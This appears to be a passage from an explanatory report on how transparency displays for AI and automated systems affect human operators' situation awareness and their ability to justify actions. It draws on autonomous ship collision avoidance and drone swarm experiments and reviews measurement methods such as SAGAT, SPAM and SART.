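# Explaining an AI System's Reasoning to Human Operators: Effects on Situation Awareness and the Ability to Justify Actions

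## What operators need to know, and what it means to justify an action

Here, an operator is anyone who supervises, directs or answers for an AI or automated system while it works. An operator may follow a group of drones on a screen, monitor a control room that mostly runs itself, or check on a software agent as it edits files. Designers often give operators extra information about the system, such as what state it is in, why it acts as it does and what it will do next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this transparency. They hope it will help operators understand events better, make better decisions, and give reasons when someone later asks, for example, why a drone flew where it did.

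### Situation awareness

Situation awareness (SA) is the technical name for a grasp of events. The idea first drew attention in aviation, as cockpit automation spread and pilots needed help following what their aircraft was doing. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) set out the model that most later work has adopted. At level 1 a person perceives what is present, at level 2 she comprehends what it means, and at level 3 she projects what will happen next.

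*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes a display for people who supervise autonomous ships from a control centre ashore, designed in preparation for an experiment with navigators. In one of the paper's traffic situations, an autonomous ship meets another vessel head-on, and its collision avoidance system is about to turn the ship 12 degrees to starboard (right).

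Level 1 awareness means that the operator has noticed the vessel ahead, its course and speed, the other traffic nearby, and the fact that her own ship is starting to turn. At level 2 she understands that the two ships are on nearly opposite courses and risk colliding, and that the turn is the ordinary lawful response. Rule 14 of the collision regulations requires two power-driven vessels in that position to each turn to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side. At level 3 she can foresee the next few minutes: the other ship should turn too, the gap between them will widen, and her own ship can then return to its route unless traffic to starboard prevents it.

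Each level builds on the one below. An operator who has missed the other vessel cannot understand the turn. One who mistakes the head-on meeting for a crossing will expect the wrong next move, because in a crossing only the vessel with the other on its starboard side must give way, while the other holds its course and speed. Because the situation has a true state, researchers can test operators' awareness of it by asking questions with known answers.

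Sanneman and Shah stress in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (2022) that information about an AI system's behaviour can support only the part of an operator's situation awareness that concerns the AI. An operator may know exactly why the software chose a starboard turn and still not know that fog is closing in.

### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

Engineers use the word "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls them "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". In remote operation and computer networking, a technology is transparent in the seeing-through sense when it is so well made that its user stops noticing it. A steering link, for example, would be transparent in this sense if the operator ashore felt that she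 was holding the ship's wheel. Seeing-into transparency makes the automation itself visible, including its goals, activities, inner workings and limits. Research on operators almost always uses the seeing-into sense, and this report does too from here on.

Invisible automation is attractive because a function that never needs attention leaves the operator free for other work, but this argument depends on the function being fail-safe. Skraaning and colleagues count the automatic flight-control function at the centre of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a deliberately invisible, or "seeing-through", design.

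### The SAT model

The most influential model of seeing-into transparency comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed what is now called the SAT model, which sorts the information on an operator's display into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considers. Level 3 covers its projections: the predicted outcome, the likelihood of success, and how uncertain those predictions are.

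On the ship, SAT level 1 would include the present course and speed and the intended 12-degree turn. Level 2 would explain the turn with a red mark on the vessel on a collision course, a label classifying the encounter as head-on, an orange mark on a second vessel that matters during the manoeuvre, and a ring around the ship showing where it has room to move. Level 3 would add the distance at which the ships are expected to pass and how much that estimate depends on the other ship also turning.

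The SAT levels are easy to confuse with Endsley's because of their numbering, but they describe the information on the screen, while hers describe the operator's awareness. The same laboratory's later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), links the two by proposing that SAT level 1 assists perception, level 2 comprehension and level 3 projection. These links are hypotheses about how displays affect people, since an operator can look at a good level 2 display without understanding it.

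The two lists also differ in that each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before, whereas a display can show some SAT levels and omit others. Chen and colleagues note that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not the reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues arrive at a similar ordering for a different reason. Their first layer shows the system's decision, because an operator presumably wants to know first whether the ship can avoid the collision. A second layer adds the analysis behind the decision, and a third adds the sensor data behind the analysis.

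It is not always clear which level a piece of information belongs to. The ship's display shows the planned track for the next three six-minute steps, which a designer could classify as plans (SAT level 1) or projections (level 3). Sanneman and Shah move the system's goals from level 1 to level 2, since goals help to explain actions. Skraaning and colleagues found that some of the interfaces researchers had built to test the model presented one level's content at another level. Two studies that both report adding "level 2" may therefore have shown their participants quite different things.

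### During the event and after it

Types of transparency also differ in timing. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, distinguishes display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of the system's actions, from explainability, which gives the logic behind an action or recommendation afterward. The committee separates them because people under heavy workload cannot absorb a long explanation, so in fast-moving situations the live display has to support the decision. Explanations mostly improve the operator's mental model, her working picture of how the system behaves, and so improve her awareness on later occasions.

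The boundary is not strict, because the committee allows that an explanation can come with a recommendation or even before it. In this sense, an explanation is any information about why the system did, proposes or will do something, and it is one form of transparency. For the ship, a "head-on" label beside the planned turn is a short explanation in real time, while a replay in the control centre that evening, with the full sensor record, is a long one after the event.

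Researchers disagree about how much to explain to operators before, during and after an AI system's work. Some argue that live transparency matters more when systems keep learning, because the operator's mental model goes out of date. The committee reports that others think people in demanding military settings will be too busy to review a system's performance as it works, so their understanding has to come from training and briefings beforehand or from reviews afterwards.

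The people who need the information after the event are also often not the ones who needed it at the time. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility, which lets operators understand and predict automation well enough to rely on it appropriately, from traceability, which lets licence holders and regulators find out how and why a failure occurred. A complete log of the ship's calculations could let an investigator trace the turn without helping the operator who had six minutes to think about it.

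### Justifying an action

An investigator will also want to hear from the operator. In the legal sense used in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022), holding someone accountable means being entitled to demand that she explain or justify her conduct, and in some cases to reprimand or punish her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which a person acts. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She then does what the normative reasons favour without acting on them. Other reasons only explain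 an action, without favouring it or motivating anyone.

An operator's justification for an action consists of reasons that were true, relevant, and available when she acted. Philosophers disagree about whether reasons must be available in this way. In a well-known example from Judith Thomson, a person who flips a light switch at home will burn her neighbour through an unforeseeable coincidence. Some hold that the burn counts against flipping the switch even though nobody could have known of it, while others hold that only facts within a person's own perspective bear on what she ought to do. The second view is more useful for assessing operators, because an assessor who adopts it won't blame an operator for missing what no instrument could have shown, or credit her for a fact that happened to support her action but came to light only the next day.

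An operator may have to give reasons for her own decision and for the system's action. "I let the turn go ahead because we were meeting head-on, Rule 14 calls for a starboard turn, and the radar showed room on that side" justifies her decision. "The software classed the contact as head-on and planned a starboard turn" explains what the system did. An accurate explanation doesn't necessarily justify the action. For example, the software may have made a bad manoeuvre because it misclassified a false radar echo as a ship. A justification can also cover only part of an action. Rule 14 supports the direction of the turn, but Rule 16 requires a vessel that must keep clear to take early and substantial action, so an operator who cites only Rule 14 hasn't shown that a 12-degree turn was large enough.

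Baum and colleagues argue that a person who makes a decision based on an AI system's recommendation often needs the system's reasons to justify that decision, because responsibility requires some knowledge of what one is doing. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager whose hiring software ranks April, a Black applicant, last. If her race drove the ranking and Herbert cannot see that, he may be responsible for rejecting her application without being responsible for discriminating against her. They also describe a decision-maker who has half of the relevant information while the system has the other half. Without access to the system's half, she cannot work out that its recommendation is terrible. Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* (2026), likewise treats the person's ability to understand the AI's proposals as a condition of meaningful human oversight.

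The argument is strongest where the operator depends on the system for her facts. A shore operator who has her own radar picture and knows the regulations can defend a starboard turn without knowing how the software arrived at it. Without the radar picture, her only defence is that the system recommended the turn, which is worth something only if she knows how reliable the system has been in similar encounters between vessels.

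Writers on explainable AI also use "justification" for something the system provides. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, found that some writers treat it as a synonym for explanation, while others distinguish the two. In the paper's medical example, an explanation describes how the AI processed a chest X-ray, while a justification adds outside information such as the patient's history or contrasting images. Physicians often wanted the justification. In the ship case, too, an investigator will probably care less about how the classifier processed its sensor data than about the chart, the rule and the position of the other vessel.

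Rationalisation looks like justification from the outside, but it means giving plausible reasons that do not reflect why someone acted or whether the action was right. Suppose the operator was reading her messages and did not notice the system's turn. When asked about it later, she says she allowed it because of Rule 14. The rule did favour the turn, so the manoeuvre was justifiable, but her account of why she allowed it is a rationalisation. She can also rationalise on the system's behalf, by assuming it turned for the same reason a competent navigator would have.

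### How awareness, decisions and reasons come apart

The ship example can illustrate each of the three outcomes separately. In one version, the operator has full awareness. She sees the other vessel, knows the two ships are meeting head-on, and foresees that they will pass safely if she turns to starboard. She still overrides the system and turns to port because that way is shorter. Her decision is bad, and she cannot justify it.

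In another version, she approves the starboard turn by habit, without looking at the traffic or knowing anything about the system's record. The decision is correct, but she was unaware of the situation and has no good reason to give for it. Sanneman and Shah describe situation awareness as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. That seems right for a whole watch at sea but too strong for a single decision, because an inattentive operator who accepts every recommendation will be correct whenever the system is.

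In the last version, she checks everything. The ships are meeting head-on, the sensors report no faults, and the display shows no contact to starboard. She approves the turn, and the ship heads towards a small wooden boat that no sensor had picked up. She was unaware of the most important object in the scene, and given all the facts, her decision was wrong. She can still justify it by saying that the instruments showed no contact and reported no fault, which is true, relevant and was available to her at the time, but she can't say that the water was clear, because it wasn't.

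### From the display to a defensible reason

Advocates of transparency assume that these outcomes nonetheless tend to occur together. Chen and colleagues described a short causal chain in which transparency gives operators a level of trust that matches the system's reliability, this leads them to use the system when they should, and performance improves. They stated explicitly that trust need not rise, since a display that reveals an unreliable system should lower it. If operators must also give reasons for their actions, the chain runs from the display to attention, comprehension, a better decision, and finally reasons they can defend.

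A cluttered display can interfere with the first step of situation awareness, which is noticing the relevant information. Endsley named attention and working memory as the critical limits on forming situation awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues divided the information identified in their task analysis into layers because they expected that showing all of it would probably overburden the operator.

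Even information that an operator notices takes effort to understand. Chen and colleagues predicted that workload would rise as displays gave operators more to read, and suggested that the system could offset this by doing some calculations for them, such as working out the odds of success. Early results did not settle how much information is too much. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the first five experiments to vary the level of transparency. It found that information about the system's reasoning generally improved operators' performance, that further information sometimes made it worse, and that operators' own ratings of workload hardly changed.

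Comprehension should improve decisions mainly by letting the operator catch the system's mistakes. In an example from the laboratory's 2018 paper, an agent shows that its plan rests on three constraints, and the operator tells it to ignore one of them because she has intelligence reports that the agent lacks. But an operator may simply agree with the system. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, a study of ship collision avoidance, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) observed a tendency towards passive decision-making when they introduced layers of transparency. The National Academies committee cites evidence that explanations can encourage over-reliance even when they contain no new information.

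The danger at the last step is that a reason can be persuasive but false. The committee points out that an explanation seems more credible when it uses the terms and formats of its field, whatever its content. An operator can also copy a reason from the screen without having understood the situation or weighed the decision. If the ship's display reads "starboard turn, head-on meeting, Rule 14" while the software is reacting to a false echo, she can copy that line into the log and sound like a competent navigator. An investigator would need the sensor record to find out that no other ship was there.

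## How comprehension and justification are measured

Most research on operators' displays is done in simulators, where the experimenter knows the true position of every ship or drone and can compare it with what the operator believes. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness across 14 earlier reviews, but there was little evidence that most of the tools work. Researchers who study transparency use only a few of these tools, along with records of what operators looked at, decided and said.

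### Freezing the simulation

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, is the tool with the most evidence behind it. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, hides the display, and asks questions, called SA probes, at all three levels of awareness. The correct answers come from the simulator's log or from an expert with full knowledge of the situation.

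Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used freezes with 31 people in a simulated cockpit. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley, who devised SAGAT.) The participants watched gauges, took over from a failing autopilot, answered radio calls and kept fuel tanks within limits. The simulation stopped 12 times in 24 minutes, and each time they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness, from a bank of 91. A level 1 question might be whether a certain pump is on. A level 2 question might be whether the fuel in a tank is rising or falling, which depends on all the pumps connected to it. A level 3 question might be whether the fuel will fall below the tank's lower limit in the next 30 seconds. Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, but a person who knows nothing will get about half of them right, so a score of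 60% shows very little awareness.

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, examined how often SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected to find. According to Moens and colleagues' summary, it did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the technique as intended, with real freezes of the simulation, enough participants, and separate results for each awareness level or question. Other studies asked all the questions at the end, combined the answers into one score, or froze the simulation only once or twice.

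These percentages count every missing difference as a failure of the instrument, although sometimes the expected difference may not have existed. Transparency researchers often don't know beforehand whether a display helps, so if SAGAT shows no gain, the display may not have worked.

SAGAT can mislead because it relies on memory. An air traffic controller doesn't need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if she knows where to find it on the screen, and controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about information that is normally in front of them. Operators can also learn from the questions what to watch for once the simulation restarts, which is a good reason to draw the questions from a large bank. Reviewers disagree about whether freezing the simulation does harm. None of the 11 studies Endsley found showed a loss of performance or a rise in workload, but other reviewers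 worry that a freeze alters the awareness it is supposed to measure. SAGAT also can't be used in a working control room, because nobody can freeze the traffic.

### A scoring example

Some probes have several correct answers, so researchers need a rule for partial credit. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting five buildings. The pilots wore a headset that showed the site as a three-dimensional miniature. At each freeze, one question was which buildings had drones working on them.

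If G is the set of correct buildings and R is the set the pilot names, the score is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union:

Score = |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R|

Suppose drones are working on buildings 1, 2 and 4.

| Pilot's answer | Overlap | Union | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 (all correct) | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2 (one missed) | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 (one false) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
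| 1, 2, 5 (one missed, one false) | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (every building) | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

Missing a building shrinks the overlap, and this lowers the score slightly more than wrongly including one, which enlarges the union. The rule treats all items as equally important, so on a question about stopped drones, forgetting one that has lost its GPS signal would lower the score as much as forgetting one that has landed normally.

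Another weakness is that a pilot who remembers nothing and names every building scores 0.60 (bottom row of the table), more than the pilot who remembered two buildings and confused the third. Naming every building scores even higher when more of them are busy. In the study, average scores on this question rose with fleet size, from 0.65 to 0.74 to 0.80. Xu and colleagues credit the live scan data on the display, which let pilots see where work was going on. But a larger fleet probably also had drones at more of the five buildings, which would have made "all of them" close to the right answer.

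### Questions while the task continues

The main alternative to freezing is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). The operator answers questions while working with the display in view, and the experimenter measures the speed and accuracy of the answers. An operator with good awareness should either know the answer or know where to look for it.

In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (1999), Durso, Hackworth and colleagues compared SPAM with other methods on 12 air traffic control instructors. For SPAM, the experimenter called the controller's landline, read out a question with two possible answers, and timed the reply. Half of the questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and the rest were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict.

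Operators may answer a SPAM question slowly because they are busy rather than because their awareness is poor. SPAM scores correlate with workload, and versions that let operators postpone a question tend to sample their awareness at quieter moments. Endsley's review found that SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of studies. SPAM also seems to be more disruptive than freezing the simulation, since the questions hurt performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked.

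### Operators' ratings of themselves

Asking operators how aware they were takes much less work than writing probes. The usual questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which operators normally fill in after the task. Xu and colleagues used a short form with three ratings from 1 to 7: the demand on the pilot's attention (D), the attention she had to spare (S), and how well she understood what was happening (U). The score is S + U − D, so it ranges from −5 to 13.

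Because the SART formula subtracts demand, the score can fall without any change in what the pilot knows. A pilot who rates her spare attention 5, her understanding 6 and the demand 3 scores 8. If the next run is harder and she raises only the demand, to 6, she scores 5. In the drone study, average SART scores fell steadily as fleets grew, from 7.67 to 6.10 to 4.83. The pilots' scores on probes about the state of the drones fell from 0.86 to 0.63, and then only to 0.61. These averages are rough because there were only six pilots, but the SART scores seem to follow the pilots' workload ratings, which rose each time the fleet grew, more closely than the probe scores.

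Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, which compared self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM, shows the same gap in a larger body of evidence. Moens and colleagues report that a few of its studies found moderate correlations between SART and the probes, while most found no significant correlation. Endsley concluded that self-ratings reflect workload and people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. One study that measured accuracy and confidence separately supports this, finding that participants with higher SART scores were more confident but gave less accurate answers. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a task has gone well, whether or not they knew what was going on.

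The choice of instrument affects what researchers conclude about transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, nine of which measured SA. One of those nine used both SAGAT and SART, and found a benefit from transparency with SAGAT but not with SART.

Many researchers skip the full questionnaire and ask only how well participants understood the system. This question roughly matches the understanding component of SART and has the same weakness. It is more useful alongside probes, because the researcher can then see whether a display raises confidence more than accuracy. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, cite Endsley's warning that low awareness combined with high confidence may be especially dangerous.

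### Process overview, gaze and clicks

Control rooms require a different kind of probe because operators there follow hundreds of slowly changing readings. Process-overview measures test whether operators have kept track of these readings, for example by asking whether a pressure has recently risen, fallen or stayed the same. The experimenter compares their answers with the plant's data. Operators can do well on these questions by following trends, without knowing why the automation opened a valve.

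Eye tracking doesn't require asking operators questions. It can show that an operator looked at a warning, which is part of level 1 awareness, but not how she interpreted it. Moens and colleagues describe a review in which ten studies compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it. Four found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure, which is weak support because studies often test several. Long looks are also ambiguous. In one of the transparency experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, people looked at the display for longer when it showed more of the system's reasoning. The researchers took this as a sign of higher workload, but it could equally have been a sign of interest.

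Smith and colleagues tried to predict SAGAT-style scores from six sensors that recorded eye movements, brain activity, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. They tested their models on data not used to train them, using a measure on which 0 means no better than always guessing the average score and 1 means perfect prediction. The results were 0.14 for perception, 0.26 for projection and 0.00 for comprehension.

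Clicks have much the same limits as gaze. A click on an information pop-up shows only that the operator opened it, though some of the drone swarm experiments treat these clicks as a sign of justification.

### Predictions, decisions and reasons

Another way to test an operator's understanding of a system is to ask her what it will do next, but she may be able to answer from habit. An operator who has watched the ship turn to starboard 20 times will predict the twenty-first turn without knowing Rule 14. Unfamiliar cases make a better test, especially ones where the habit and the rule lead to different predictions.

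Predictions are also hard to score because the operator may intervene and change the outcome. Xu and colleagues asked pilots which building the drones would finish next if operations continued unchanged. They scored an answer 1 if it was consistent with the pilot's stated reason and 0 if it wasn't. Pilots therefore don't lose points for events nobody could foresee, but a pilot with a false belief about the fleet can still score 1 if the answer follows from that belief.

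Researchers can also assess the operator's decisions. When a system offers advice, they count correct acceptances, where the operator accepts good advice, and correct rejections, where she rejects bad advice. Overall accuracy combines the two, so it can hide a failure to catch errors. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An operator who accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the errors. A second operator catches 8 of the 10 errors but also rejects 9 good recommendations, so she is 89% accurate. She may still be the better supervisor if accepting bad advice means a collision.

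Durso and colleagues planted errors in an air traffic simulation. Pilots read back instructions wrongly or ignored them, and observers timed how long the controllers took to correct the errors. Planted errors test the kind of vigilance that supervisors need, but each one covers only a single event. A controller who catches a wrong read-back may still miss a conflict elsewhere on the screen.

Finally, researchers can ask operators to give their reasons. Some record operators describing what they are doing and thinking as they work, while others interview them or collect written answers afterwards. Spoken commentary shows what the operator had in mind at the time, but talking takes attention away from the task. Asking afterwards avoids this distraction but gives operators more time to forget or rationalise. With either method, someone has to judge the answers and may give a fluent operator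 credit for a poor reason.

### How closely awareness tracks performance

Awareness and performance do not always rise together, so a measure of one cannot reliably stand in for a measure of the other. Endsley's 2021 review reported average correlations between the two of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, pointed out that these averages left out every result that fell short of at least marginal statistical significance. When they included all 241 results from 38 of the same papers, the average correlation was 0.29.

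Endsley justified the filter by noting that not all awareness matters to every measure of performance. Knowing a ship's speed, for example, won't help with a task that depends on its fuel. But a researcher has to decide what is relevant before seeing the results. If she keeps only the strong correlations, she will find a strong relationship in almost any data.

A larger analysis by Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) covered 678 results from 77 papers and ten ways of measuring SA. The average correlation between measured SA and performance was 0.26, so SA accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. Plausible values for a single result ranged from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies in the journal *Ergonomics*, found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. This fits the earlier figures reasonably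 well, because psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate.

The relationship can even reverse. In Durso and colleagues' experiment, controllers who were better at answering questions about the future had less work left at the end of a run, while those who were better at questions about the present had more. Durso and colleagues suggest that some controllers may concentrate on the present at the expense of planning. The sample was small, but the result is a good reason to report the levels of awareness separately. It also means that researchers have to measure decisions to find out whether a display improves them.

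### Probes that miss understanding

A probe question reveals little about operators' comprehension if the display shows the answer. Suppose one group of operators sees the label "head-on" beside the other ship and a second group doesn't. If the experimenter asks what kind of encounter it is, the first group will do better, but only because they can read the answer off the screen. If the experimenter hides the display during the question, the question tests whether they remember the label.

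Linkov and Vanžura describe a driving study in which experienced drivers answered SAGAT questions better than novices when the screen went black. The difference disappeared when the last image stayed visible, presumably because novices could then see on the screen what the experienced drivers already knew.

The problem can affect questions that researchers classify as comprehension. In the drone study, one such question was why certain drones had stopped flying automatically. The interface showed a "Low GPS" notice when a drone lost its position signal, so a pilot could answer correctly by remembering the notice. A better question, such as whether the drone could safely resume from where it was, would require the pilot to combine several facts or apply them to a new case. For the ship, the experimenter could ask whether the same turn would be right if the other vessel were approaching from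 starboard.

Another problem is that many probes cover only the outside world, not the AI system. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, each drone chose its next wall by looking for a nearby one with few other drones on it. Pilots were not asked why a drone had gone where it had. A pilot could therefore answer all six questions correctly while believing the drones picked walls at random.

The mismatch can hide a display's benefits. In one nuclear control room experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, operators received new displays of what the automation was doing and had done. The researchers found no improvement in awareness on a process-overview measure. The displays may have taught the operators nothing, or they may have taught them about the automation, which questions about the plant would not reveal. An experiment needs separate questions about the plant and the automation to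 distinguish these possibilities.

### What a test of justification would need

None of these instruments measures justification itself. A test would have to establish that the operator's reasons were true, relevant and available to her when she acted, and that she acted on them. The experimenter would therefore need a record of the actual situation, the sensor data, the software's calculations and what the screen showed at that moment.

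Suppose an operator approves the starboard turn and gives two reasons: the ships were meeting head-on, and the water to starboard was clear. According to the log, the first reason is true but the second is false, because a fishing boat had been on her screen to starboard for two minutes. Half marks would be too generous, since the safety of the turn depended on the water being clear. Scorers would have to decide in advance which facts a sound justification must include.

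The experimenter should ask the operator for her reasons right after the decision, before she learns the outcome. The operator should answer in her own words, since a list of options would supply reasons she hadn't thought of. She should give separate reasons for her own decision and for the system's action. Scorers shouldn't know which display she used or whether the ship got through safely, or they may mark a lucky guess as good judgement.

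Some of the system's explanations must be wrong in ways the operator could discover from the radar picture or another source. Otherwise she can get full marks by copying the label on the screen.

Rationalisation is the hardest problem to rule out. One check is to change the fact the operator cited as her reason. If she says she approved the turn because the starboard side was clear, the experimenter can put a vessel there in a later run. If she notices the vessel and approves the same turn anyway, the clear water probably wasn't her reason the first time. The experimenter would need a probe to confirm that she noticed the vessel, and several such runs, because people also change their minds. The experiment should also include a group who make the same decisions without having to explain them, because expecting to give reasons may change how people decide.

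## The drone swarm experiments on direct and indirect transparency

Two papers from 2020 tried to measure whether a display helps operators justify their actions. Both concern one person supervising 800 simulated drones. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, March 2020) compared two ways of drawing the drones on a screen. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, September 2020) added a comparison of two ways for the drones to reach decisions. It reuses the March paper's participants and data, so it is not an independent check. The journal *Swarm Intelligence* published the March analysis in 2021, under the same title and with the same conclusion (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2021).

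### The factor map

Roundtree and colleagues build on the definition of transparency behind the SAT model and add that the information must be easy to use. To make this measurable, they mapped the properties that the literature on people and machines connects with transparency. Direct factors are linked straight to transparency, and the September paper has seven: explainability, usability, performance, information, understanding, observability (whether the operator can perceive what the drones are doing) and directability (whether the operator can steer them). Indirect factors connect to transparency only through other factors, and include timing, workload, control, reliability, situation awareness, predictability and justification.

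A forecast of where a group of drones is heading, for example, saves the operator from having to work that out herself. This helps her draw conclusions and justify a particular command. These connections are shown as lines on the map.

The map mixes causes with effects. Roundtree and colleagues introduce the indirect factors as things that affect transparency, but a few lines later they say that a poor display lowers situation awareness. Predictability is both a feature that designers can build in by showing forecasts and something the researchers measure in the operator's behaviour. The map shows justification as a contributor to transparency, but in the hypotheses it is a result. If the ability to justify actions is part of what transparency means, a display that improves it is more transparent by definition, and no experiment could find that transparency failed to improve it. Designers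 can still use the map as a checklist.

The distinction between direct and indirect isn't firm either. The March paper describes information and understanding as direct factors in its text but lists both as indirect in its tables.

The researchers then assigned each measurement to several factors. For example, they treated opening a pop-up about a site as evidence about explainability, information, usability, effectiveness and justification. These uses can conflict. The team also predicted that a more usable display would need fewer clicks, so an extra pop-up can count in favour of justification but against usability.

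### One operator and 800 drones

The task imitates how honeybees look for a new nest. Scouts inspect possible sites, return to the swarm and recruit others, and when enough of them agree, the whole swarm moves. In the simulation, four groups of 200 drones searched a city area of about two square kilometres. Each group's drones could explore up to 500 metres from their hub. Sites had values between 67 and 100 and appeared on the operator's map as the drones found them. Each group had to move its hub to the best site within range and then choose again from its new position.

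Drones began uncommitted. A drone that had visited a site could come to favour it and try to recruit others back at the hub. When 30% of a group favoured the same site, the group became committed to it, and at 50% the group moved.

The operator could influence the drones with three commands. "Investigate" made ten uncommitted drones support a site she chose, and she could repeat it. "Abandon" made a group ignore a site. "Decide" sent a group to a site immediately, but only if at least 30% of the group's drones already supported that site. The operator also had to stop two groups from moving to the same site.

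A group of drones may find a mediocre site next to its hub and an excellent one 450 metres away. Drones reach the near site sooner and return more often to recruit, so the group may choose the worse site. The first decision model, M2, corrects for distance and can reach a decision without human help. Under the second model, M3, the drones find and assess sites but can't build agreement, so the operator has to gather support for a site and give the final order.

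The individual display showed every drone as a mark on the map, coloured by its state. Drones flying back and forth to a popular site formed visible streams. The summary display replaced the drones of each group with a single icon made of four boxes, one for each state, and each box brightened as more drones entered its state. Each site on the summary display was half green, for its value, and half blue, for its support.

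Both displays had the same pop-ups. Right-clicking on a site showed what percentage of each group supported it, and right-clicking on a hub showed how many drones were in each state. Left-clicking on a hub outlined the sites within its range and marked any that the group had abandoned.

Very little of this explains why the system behaved as it did. The interface gave reasons when it refused a command, such as too few drones supporting the site. The support percentages showed how close a group was to moving, but not whether its drones favoured a site because it was good or because it was near.

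Each person completed one trial with each model. A trial had an easy part and a hard part, each about ten minutes long. In the hard part, the best sites were far from the hubs. The experimenters asked 12 SA probes per trial, one a minute, while the task continued. One perception probe was "What collectives are investigating Target 3?", where a collective is a group of drones and a target is a site. One comprehension probe was "Which Collective has achieved a majority support for Target 7?", and one projection probe was "Will support for Target 1 decrease?"

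### What the operators knew

After each trial, participants also rated how often they had understood the drones' behaviour, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The table shows these ratings alongside the percentage of probes answered correctly.

| Display and model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, M2 | 59% | 72% | 65% | 4.89 |
| Summary, M2 | 92% | 88% | 90% | 5.82 |
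| Individual, M3 | 80% | 65% | 52% | 5.93 |
| Summary, M3 | 94% | 91% | 77% | 5.93 |

People with the summary display did better at every level under both models, and all the differences were statistically significant. Under M3, the gap in comprehension was 26 percentage points, yet both groups rated their understanding at 5.93. A researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the two displays were equally good.

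Self-ratings were not always so misleading. Under M2 they were better with the summary display, as were scores on the probes and on the SART questionnaire that Roundtree and colleagues used in March (6.68 against 4.64). The ratings were misleading when people with the individual display moved from M2 to M3. Their self-rated understanding rose by one point, while their comprehension score fell from 72% to 65% and their projection score from 65% to 52%. Neither fall was significant, but only perception showed any sign of the improvement they reported. Perhaps giving the orders made them feel that they understood the drones.

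The summary display's advantage on the probes has several possible causes. One is that 16 of the 24 prepared questions depended on numbers in the pop-ups, so an operator with the right pop-up open could often read off the answer. Under M2, people with the summary display kept the pop-up for the site they eventually chose open for 31% of the decision time, compared with 22% for people with the individual display. But this can't fully explain the advantage, because under M3 the summary group kept it open for less of the time (44% against 51%) and still scored far higher.

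Clutter doesn't seem to have hindered them. Because of open pop-ups, objects covered slightly more of the screen with the summary display than with the individual one, about 31% versus 30% under M2.

The labels may have lowered the scores of the group with the individual display. Hubs had Roman numerals and sites had ordinary numbers, and people in this group often confused them. Someone who misread a label and answered about hub III instead of site 3 would be scored as lacking awareness.

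A bigger problem is that the two displays were tested in separate experiments. At Oregon State University, 28 people used the individual display, and at Vanderbilt University, 28 people used the summary display. Participants were not randomly assigned to displays, and the monitors and software also differed. The groups scored similarly on a spatial reasoning test, and the Vanderbilt group rated their own video game skill lower, so neither spatial reasoning nor video game skill explains the Vanderbilt group's lead.

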